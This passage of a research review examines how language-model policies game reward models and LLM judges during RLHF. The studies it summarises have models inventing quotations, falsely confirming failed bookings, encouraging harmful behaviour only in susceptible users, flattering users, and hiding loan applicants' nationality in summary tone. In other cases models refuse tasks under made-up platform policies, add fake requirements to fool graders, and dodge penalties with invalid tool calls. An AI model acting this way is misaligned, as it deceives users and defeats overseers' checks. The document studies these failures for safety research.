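| Original model and prompts | No | Fell slightly, from about 52% to 50% |
| New model and prompts | No | Stayed close to chance |
| New model and prompts | Yes | Rose from 49% to 72% |

The last two rows differ only in access to the story, so they are good evidence that this access matters a great deal for accuracy. With the story, reward and accuracy rose together.

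The evidence about what caused the gaming is weaker. Chandna and colleagues blame it entirely on the missing information, but they report no gaming in the middle row, where the information is still missing. The new model or the new prompts must have made the difference there, and the researchers did not test the two separately. The new prompts also describe a check that marks whether each quotation matches the story. This check would directly discourage invented quotations, one of the trained model's main methods of persuasion.

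They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls while the reward rises. If the reward rose in the middle run while accuracy stayed flat, that run would still be an example of judge-gaming, even though they wouldn't count it as reward hacking.

The re-run covers only one of the three settings and included no human evaluators. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, which limited how many the team could do. The increase in human false positives is therefore still the only measurement of its kind for these models, and the re-run can't show whether the new models would have misled people. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human approval can reward misleading people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied that risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated user feedback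 instead of paid raters.

### The authors' reply

In a reply included in the LessWrong post, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately gave the reward model limited information to simulate flawed supervision. Real raters with little time cannot check every answer against a long article, and the judges in earlier experiments with the same stories did not see the full text either. They also defend the shortened inputs, saying that common training software cuts long texts and that many companies can't afford to train on full-length ones, even if the largest laboratories can.

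They also defend calling the deception unintended, since they never instructed the model to deceive, gave it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that a flawed reward alone does not make the result intentional, because ordinary preference models have flaws too. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", a model built to display a problem so researchers can study it, and accept that people may disagree about how to distinguish intended from unintended deception.

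The last part of the defence is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which criticised earlier studies for using unusual training methods to produce misleading behaviour and claimed to study behaviour that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". A reader commenting on the LessWrong post makes the same objection and adds that other papers have cited the work as an example of such behaviour arising naturally. The reply is more convincing on intent, because a badly informed judge can reward a model for deceiving even if nobody wants it to deceive.

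### Can a judge without the story stand in for a busy rater?

A rater with three minutes can still check part of an answer. Suppose a wrong answer relies on four quotations, one of them invented, while a right answer quotes accurately. A rater who checks one quotation at random against the story will catch the invention a quarter of the time, while a judge without the story could not catch it at all. If the two answers are otherwise equally convincing, the right one gets more approval from raters on average. In Rad and colleagues' model of training, even a small difference like this slowly raises accuracy, but a real policy might learn to invent things that raters rarely check.

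Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in the earlier experiments also had help. They could read a debate or question the model, and a tool confirmed whether quotations were genuine. The task-specific reward model was trained on verdicts from one of these experiments, but it had neither the story nor the tool. It could learn which kinds of argument people had found convincing, but it couldn't check whether a new argument was true.

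So a judge without the story is a poor model of a rater who has the story but little time. It is a better model of a judge who has no access to the evidence, such as one who reads an agent's final report without seeing the database, or a research summary without its sources. Developers use judges like these, so the experiment is relevant even if omitting the story was a mistake.

Withholding the story from the policy is harder to defend as a way to simulate busy raters, because it has nothing to do with the raters. It took away the policy's best alternative to persuasion, which was doing the task better. In ordinary RLHF, a policy can often raise its reward that way, which may partly explain why Ouyang and colleagues' trained model made things up less often.

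Access to the evidence may not be enough either. Zhou's maths judge had the full problem but became strict only once it had to write down its own answer first. Zhou recommends this step for reference-free judges in general. On a reading question, the judge would need the story before writing its answer, or the answer would only be a guess.

The human result for the stories is still informative, despite the faults in the training. The policy learned to persuade a judge with no access to the story, and its arguments then worked better on people who had the story in front of them. This suggests that the reward model and the people shared some weaknesses, and that a brief look at the source did not protect people from them. However, the 24-point rise under these conditions is not a good estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF.

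The programming result is better supported, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward came from running the code. But it applies to training on two easy tests, and a developer with 34 tests per problem would normally use more of them.

### Later tests with people

The closest later experiments with people leave out the training, so they test whether people can judge a model's arguments, not whether RLHF makes those arguments more misleading. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. In one, designed to simulate the kind of supervision that RLHF relies on, people chose between two statements, questioned a single AI adviser (Claude Opus 4.5), and chose again. The researchers assigned the adviser the true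 statement in some conversations and the false one in others.

Accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which is no detectable change. The adviser may still have changed people's minds. If it argued for each side about equally often and was equally persuasive on both, accuracy would end up near 50% however many people it persuaded. When two copies of the model argued for opposite statements instead, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

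People did somewhat better in *Confirmation bias* (2025), a preregistered study in which they read a model's answer and then did their own research online. The odds they gave the model's answer rose by a factor about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong. Access to other sources may have helped them, but the wrong answers may also have been less convincing. Nobody had trained the model to win these people's approval, and such training could shrink the difference.

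*Machine Bullshit* (2025) includes an experiment in which more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating from evaluators after RLHF. On one benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements. These results concern ratings and wording, so they don't show how often people would accept a wrong answer.

Results from model judges don't reliably predict how people will respond. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who read debates about COVID-19 claims judged 70.1% of them correctly, while language models playing the part of similar people reached 78.5%. Carro and colleagues also found mixed effects among models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The people in that study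 started much lower, partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

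## Does immediate approval predict lasting success?

In the story task, the right answer was in the text, so a rater with enough time could have found it. But a judge often has to score an answer before anyone knows how well it worked, which can favour answers that hide a drawback.

Suppose a shopping assistant recommends a cheap printer that doesn't work with some phones. One answer leaves this out, and every user rates it 5 out of 5. Another mentions it, and users rate it 4 because the news is a little disappointing. Six in ten of the people who got the first answer have a phone that doesn't work with the printer, and they lower their rating to 1 when they try to print.

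| Answer | Average rating at once | Average rating a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the drawback | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Mentions the drawback | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Training on the first column reinforces hiding the drawback, while training on the second reinforces mentioning it. If the drawback affected fewer than a quarter of buyers, hiding it would score higher in both columns. Immediate approval can therefore predict lasting success fairly well where hidden drawbacks rarely matter, but poorly where they often do.

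### Rating a purchase before and after the result

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how the timing of feedback affects chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could choose one of three options or none. The chatbot could see every option's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and compared pairs of conversations to produce the training data. Under immediate feedback, Llama compared the conversations without knowing how the purchase had turned out. Under hindsight feedback, a simulation first showed it whether the chosen product met the requirement.

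The researchers defined the customer's true utility as

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer chose nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the choice did not meet the requirement} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable option}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if it did} \end{cases}$$

A customer who paid $1,500 when a suitable television cost $1,000 would score 0.67. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

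| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on immediate feedback also lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy at spotting invented claims in a question-answering test unrelated to shopping, from 57% to 50%. After hindsight training, its accuracy was 58%.

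Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is the share of buyers who returned it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
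|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same first ratings, although one was much worse for its customers. First ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but had no detectable correlation with it for the other. So a developer could confirm that ratings predict good outcomes for an honest model, train on those ratings, and end up with a model whose ratings no longer predict good outcomes.

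Participants shopped for an assigned requirement. The study had no untrained chatbot for comparison, so it can't show how much harm the immediate feedback did, though in the simulations true utility fell steadily during training on that feedback. Both policies were small models that are now several generations old.

A more basic problem is that the experiment changed both what the judge knew and when it judged. The product details showed from the start whether a television had 8K resolution, so a judge with those details could have caught the false claim at once. The results are strong evidence for giving judges the relevant facts, but weaker evidence about outcomes that nobody can look up, such as whether a program will still work next year.

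For those outcomes, a simulation has to make a prediction, which can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that it can still help, because a simulator that isn't given the chatbot's claims can't be misled by them. When they used the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model as a less accurate simulator, PPO training still reached a utility of 0.12.

They also derived how much a judge can miss by stopping early. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, a comparison of two policies that looks *N* steps ahead differs from the full comparison by at most

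$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

where *r*<sub>max</sub> and *r*<sub>min</sub> are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, out of a possible 10. This works because the formula treats distant consequences as unimportant. It suits a printer better than a medical decision whose effects appear years later.

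### Learning which users to mislead

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. In one task, a booking tool failed out of the user's sight. Users tended to react badly when told of an error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would discover the failure only later. Users also differ in what they reward, and a model can learn to treat them differently.

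In another task, which resembled therapy, some simulated users approved when the model encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use, while the rest approved of sound advice. The users' descriptions of themselves contained clues to which group they were in, such as signs of being easily convinced. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and behaved properly with the other 98%.

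A policy that encouraged every user would lose approval from 98% of them, whereas one that can identify the susceptible 2% gains their approval without losing anyone else's. Such behaviour is easy to miss. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity also showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users.

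Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, so that the failed booking never came up.

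The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. The result held for other models, including Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters, but all of them date from 2024.

### Training on real reactions

Meta has run similar training with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart reaction, which users give to about one reply in 1,000. They then trained Llama-3-70B with this reward and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

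In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts became 9.7% more frequent when the new reward had a weight of 0.1, and 28% more frequent at 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Helpfulness scores fell further at the higher weight, while safety scores fell by similar amounts at both weights. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Too much optimisation produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which makes sense because users often give a heart when they close a conversation.

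Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they seemed to reflect longer-term satisfaction. Users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the replies they received on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. If 40% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds would mean that about 42% stay. People who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often, so the correlation doesn't show that training for hearts keeps users. Return visits also don't show that the chatbot's advice worked.

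### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

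OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions specifically tracked sycophancy. In a small live comparison, users seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The live comparison was a weak check because OpenAI's measures in such comparisons include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the training had also rewarded.

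After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its release process and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the live comparisons look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. None of these changes explicitly involves checking how users fare weeks later.

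The OpenAI case shows that approval can mislead even a developer that has far more data than any of the experiments had. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no test of the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. OpenAI also did not report how many users followed bad advice.

### Newer evidence from deployed assistants

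More recent data suggest that the underlying preference persists. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three received a thumbs-up more often than average.

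Some users later changed their minds. In about 50 cases, people sent partners, relatives or romantic interests messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately. In about 50 others, people acted on conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most went on believing them. Asking this second group for a rating a month later might not have helped, because delayed feedback corrects an early mistake only if the user finds out about it.

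These groups are small, and the method could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. The data also can't show whether training on thumbs-up ratings caused the behaviour.

Training can instead reward something closer to the outcome than an opinion. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding agent on users' responses to its work. In a live comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An edit that the user keeps is better evidence of success than a thumbs-up. However, users typically respond within an hour and the company can release a new version every five hours, so this reward can't reflect whether the code still works after a change next month.

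The agent also found two ways to avoid being penalized for failure. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the agent learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures. It caught the second by monitoring how often the agent edited code, and then changed the reward.

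Both tricks resemble the way the booking model talks users out of travelling, since each keeps a bad result out of the record. A reward based on outcomes therefore needs to count the tasks that an agent avoids. Liang and colleagues' measure does this only partly, because it gives a score of 0 both when an agent talks a customer out of buying a suitable product and when a customer rightly buys nothing.

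### The case against waiting for outcomes

Rewarding later outcomes gives an agent a reason to influence how they turn out on paper. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that this could become dangerous once agents can carry out plans that their overseers do not understand. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, rewards each step separately. The two approaches give the first step credit for

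$$\text{ordinary training: } r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \qquad \text{MONA: } r_1 + a_1$$

where *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and *a*<sub>1</sub> is an overseer's prediction of how useful the first step will be. The overseer must make this prediction without seeing what the step leads to.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on hidden tests. With MONA, the test-writing step earned no credit for the program's later score. The model received less total reward and wrote better programs.

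In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. MONA did not produce this behaviour.

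But the behaviour returned when the researchers based approval on a simulated outcome. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and rewarded the summary according to the resulting decision. The model learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues present this as a failure of hindsight feedback and cite Liang and colleagues' method as an example of the approach they want to avoid.

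The two teams worry about models influencing different things. A shopping chatbot can change what a customer expects from a television but not what the television does, so the outcome is safer to reward. The loan model could affect the later decision through its summary, so the outcome was unsafe to reward. Coding agents may face both problems, because they can oversell their work to a user and change the tests that later measure it.

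MONA would not fix the shopping chatbot, because the chatbot can win approval with a single false answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent sycophancy in individual replies or remove an agent's incentive to mislead the overseer. The method can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that look bad at first. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and advised developers to improve monitoring first.

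Longer horizons also create practical problems. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became too unstable to produce more harmful behaviour than one or two steps had. Han and colleagues warn that signals such as whether users return are much harder to predict from a reply than immediate reactions are. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents work for hours without supervision, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

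## Does a stronger judge solve the problem?

Waiting for outcomes is often impractical, so developers may try to improve the judge instead. They can use a larger model, let the model reason before it gives a verdict, or combine the verdicts of several models. In experiments, policies learned to game all three kinds of judge, though they gamed some kinds much less than others.

### Larger judges

Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against eight judges, in 12 pairings. The judges differed in how lenient they were at the start, so Wang set each one's threshold to accept 80% of correct answers and then measured how far training raised its false-positive rate, as a share of the room that was left:

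$$\text{extra share} = \frac{\text{FPR}_{\text{now}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{start}}}{1 - \text{FPR}_{\text{start}}}$$

With the larger policy and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the false-positive rate rose from 22% to 54%, so the extra share was 0.32/0.78, or 0.41. An extra share of 1 would mean the judge ended up accepting every wrong answer.

The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems at the start. AUC measures the judge's initial skill as the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

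| Judge | AUC | FPR before | FPR in steps 101–150 | Extra share | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama, 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama, 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |

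Within each model family, the policy gamed the larger judge less. But size is a poor predictor across families, since the policy gamed the 7B OLMo judge at least as much as the 3B Qwen one.

The best judge, Qwen 7B, prevented the loss of accuracy that weaker judges caused. But it did not detectably improve either policy, whereas correct rewards improved the larger one. The judge also still came to accept about half of the policies' wrong answers.

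### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

Better judges resist gaming for longer. The reason may be the judge's skill alone or, as Kenton and colleagues suggest, the gap between the judge's ability and the policy's. If the gap matters, a judge that works today may fail against a stronger policy next year.

Wang measured the gap as

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1 - \text{AUC}} - \ln\frac{s}{1 - s}$$

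where *s* is the policy's accuracy before training. The smaller policy with the 3B Qwen judge has a gap of 2.40, while the larger policy with the 7B Qwen judge has a gap of 1.49. If the gap set the pace, the 3B judge should have held out at least as long. Instead, its extra share reached 0.5 at about step 26, compared with about step 90 for the 7B judge. A second comparison of this kind, also chosen in advance, gave the same result.

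Across all 12 pairings, the judge's AUC had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the extra share (interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies tended to game the more skilled judges less. The gap's correlation with the extra share was −0.30, which Wang could not distinguish from zero. These results seem to favour the judge's own skill as the explanation, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so Wang does not claim to have told the two explanations apart.

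The study had only two policies. For each policy, the gap is the judge's AUC, rescaled, minus a constant, so both measures rank that policy's judges in the same order. They can disagree only in comparisons across the two policies. By Wang's figures, they disagree in 9 of the 66 comparisons between policy-judge pairings. The judge's AUC predicts the right order in all nine, but each of the nine involves the larger policy with either the 3B or the 7B Qwen judge. The case for the judge's own skill therefore depends heavily on those two pairings.

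AUC also depends partly on the policy. All four judges that Wang paired with both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. For example, the 1.5B Qwen judge's AUC was 0.74 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.68 on the larger one's. Even if a judge's skill is what matters, a fixed judge may therefore become less accurate as policies improve.

These experiments barely test judges weaker than the policy. One judge had 0.6 billion parameters, compared with the policy's 1.5 billion, but it solved nearly as many problems (58.5% versus 61%). The policy gamed this judge almost completely, as it did the 1.5B Qwen judge.

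### Judges that reason first

Wang's judges answered Yes or No immediately. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with judges that reason before scoring. The tasks were general requests, such as writing an essay, which have no answer key, so the team used OpenAI's large reasoning model gpt-oss-120b as the standard.

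gpt-oss-120b scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only a score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then received rewards for matching its scores. The team then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, using the judges' scores as rewards, and gpt-oss-120b graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

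The policies gamed the non-reasoning judges in the familiar way. Most reached the maximum score from the judge they trained against, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a penalty for moving away from the policy's starting point prevented the fall.

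With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Based on these scores alone, reasoning would seem to have solved the problem.

The answers were refusals. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The Llama-3.1-8B policy replied that platform policy did not allow it to write essays or any other text. It then wrote a marker to suggest that its response had ended and a note that the response had "correctly refused the task". Below this, it made up a policy that banned essays and personal development plans. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated the request as forbidden, and it scored the answer 9 out of 9.

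Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 answers they inspected. The grading instructions already told gpt-oss-120b to look for text designed to win a high score. The team rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but the judge still did not catch it.

The policy scored well with gpt-oss-120b despite never receiving rewards from it. The smaller judge may have picked up the larger model's weaknesses while learning to imitate that model's reasoning. The team also trained reasoning judges through rewards alone, without imitation. Policies trained against those judges got high scores from them but not from gpt-oss-120b.

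Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge must learn from the reasoning of the standard, gpt-oss-120b, to be effective. But the highest scores came from refusals, so imitating gpt-oss-120b may instead have taught the judge to be fooled by the same things. The same doubt applies to their finding that judges that reasoned longer produced better policies, because they measured policy quality by gpt-oss-120b's scores.

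### Leaderboards graded by models

The trick also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge. Arena-Hard-V2 has 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 harder ones, many of them about software or maths. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from a baseline model. On creative writing, where the baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that had learned to refuse scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The Llama policy scored 39.1% on the hard prompts.

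Liu and colleagues trained a second Llama policy against a reasoning judge that compared two answers instead of scoring one. After a correction for style, the policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and 86.8%. Without the correction, the policy scored above 97% on both sets.

In the example the team printed, this policy did attempt the task. The user wanted a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a script and claimed to have tested it on a Mac, although it could not run code. It then restated the user's request with extra requirements, such as two particular headings and the word "done" at the end, and wrote an answer that met them. GPT-4.1 treated the added requirements as the user's own and marked down the baseline's answer for ignoring them.

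On the hard prompts, the benchmark's instructions have the judge write its own answer before looking at the other two. This resembles the step that made Zhou's maths judge much stricter. The step failed here because the judge could already see the policy's answer, including the invented requirements, and wrote its own answer to satisfy them. Writing an answer first helps only if the judge answers the user's question without the requirements the policy added.

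The policies did not train on this benchmark or against GPT-4.1. A developer could therefore top such a leaderboard without trying to cheat, even if they kept its judge out of training. Anyone who read a few answers would notice the refusals immediately. The invented requirements would be harder to notice because they appear in a long response that also contains a script.

It is uncertain how large this risk is for current leaderboards. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark than the one trained from Llama. GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, and these tricks may not work on newer judges.

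### Why agreement scores did not foresee it

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 answers from ordinary models. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is 100 when agreement is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement | What the trained policies fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Training judge only |
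| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Training judge and gpt-oss-120b |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Training judge only |
| 8B, reasoning learned from rewards alone | 86.0 | Training judge only |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Training judge and gpt-oss-120b |
| 4B, reasoning learned from rewards alone | 85.1 | Training judge only |

The agreement scores are within five points of each other and do not predict what happened in training. Ordinary models rarely refuse to write an essay by citing an invented policy, so the 738 answers probably contained few or no such refusals.

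A larger or more varied sample would not have solved the problem, because it would still have measured agreement with gpt-oss-120b rather than correctness. A judge that matched that model perfectly would also have given the refusals 9 out of 9. To find this weakness in advance, the team would have needed people or some other independent check to grade answers of this kind.

Wang's results are somewhat more favorable to static tests, since a judge's AUC helped predict how badly a policy would game it. Wang measured AUC against known answers on the policy's own output, and the judges' AUCs also covered a much wider range, from 0.68 to 0.89. In a blind test, AUC ranked three new judges correctly, but a random ranking would do so one time in six. A static test may therefore help a developer avoid a very weak judge but not choose between several good ones. It may also work only for judges that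 haven't been fine-tuned for grading, since Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original but easier to game.

### Panels of judges

If judges make different mistakes, one should reject a wrong answer that another accepts. Zhou tested this on the wrong answers from the self-grading experiment, using judges that were not used in the training. The table shows each judge's false-positive rate in one run. The panel accepted an answer only if the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all did.

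| Judge | Policy's wrong answers before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (same model as the policy) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of three families | 44% | 55% |

The panel did little better than its strictest member, Llama, would have done alone. It also rejected more correct answers, accepting only about 64% of them after training. The 55% comes from the panel's best run, and the average over three runs was 65%.

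The panel was weak because each judge accepted a large share of wrong answers and the judges often accepted the same ones. Before training, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers. If the three judges had erred independently, it would have accepted about 24% (0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76), so the overlap mattered a great deal. After training, the panel accepted 55%, but independent judges would still have accepted 47%, so the leniency of each judge explains most of the panel's failures.

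Training spread errors that the whole panel already accepted, but it also produced new ones. In 255 cases, all three judges accepted the answer given after training but had not all accepted the one given before. In 117 of those cases, none of them had accepted the earlier answer.

Zhou then used the panel's verdict as the training reward. Over three runs, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in true accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. That increase is larger than the one in the table, where the policy trained only on its own verdicts. The comparison is rough, because the panel experiment used a subset of 128 questions and Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy and one panel member. Still, it suggests that a policy trained to satisfy several judges may learn errors that other judges also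 accept.

### The shared-plausibility argument

Zhou explains these results with a simple model. Suppose every wrong answer has some degree of plausibility, *s*, and each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it is. Suppose also that judges' verdicts on answers of equal plausibility are independent. If *q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*) is the chance that judge *i* accepts a wrong answer of plausibility *s*, a panel that requires unanimity has a false-positive rate of

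$$\text{FPR}_{\text{panel}} = \mathbb{E}\big[q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)\big] \;\ge\; \text{FPR}_1 \times \text{FPR}_2 \times \text{FPR}_3$$

where 𝔼 is the average over all wrong answers. For example, suppose that half of the wrong answers look plausible and each judge accepts 90% of those, but only 20% of the others. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 55%. Independent judges would unanimously accept 0.55³, or 17% of wrong answers. The real panel accepts 73% of the plausible half and 1% of the rest, which averages 37%. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the panel accepts 73%.

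Majority and weighted votes have the same problem. Under any voting rule where an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection, making an answer more plausible can raise its chance of acceptance but never lower it.

The argument relies heavily on the assumption that all judges respond to one common quality, but real judges may also have separate weaknesses. Wang showed a 3B Llama judge the wrong answers that policies had learned to write for Qwen judges. The Llama judge accepted a larger share of the answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges than of ordinary wrong answers, by 0.07 to 0.36. For answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge, the difference was only 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other. The policies trained against Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges did not fool gpt-oss-120b.

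The assumption that judges are independent at equal plausibility can be wrong in either direction. Zhou calls it the best case for a panel because any further correlation between the judges would make the panel worse. But if one judge is good at spotting arithmetic slips and another at spotting faulty plans, they may disagree more often than the model assumes, and the panel would do better than predicted.

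Combining different judges helped more with code. Before any training, three judges from two families unanimously accepted 16% of a small model's wrong programs, while the strictest of them alone accepted 26%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the unanimous rate would have been less than half as high.

### How many opinions a panel contains

Two studies measured how much judges' errors overlap, without training a policy against them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. They estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth with

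$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five small open-weight models, each with two different prompts, made ten judges with a correlation of 0.21. By this measure they were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

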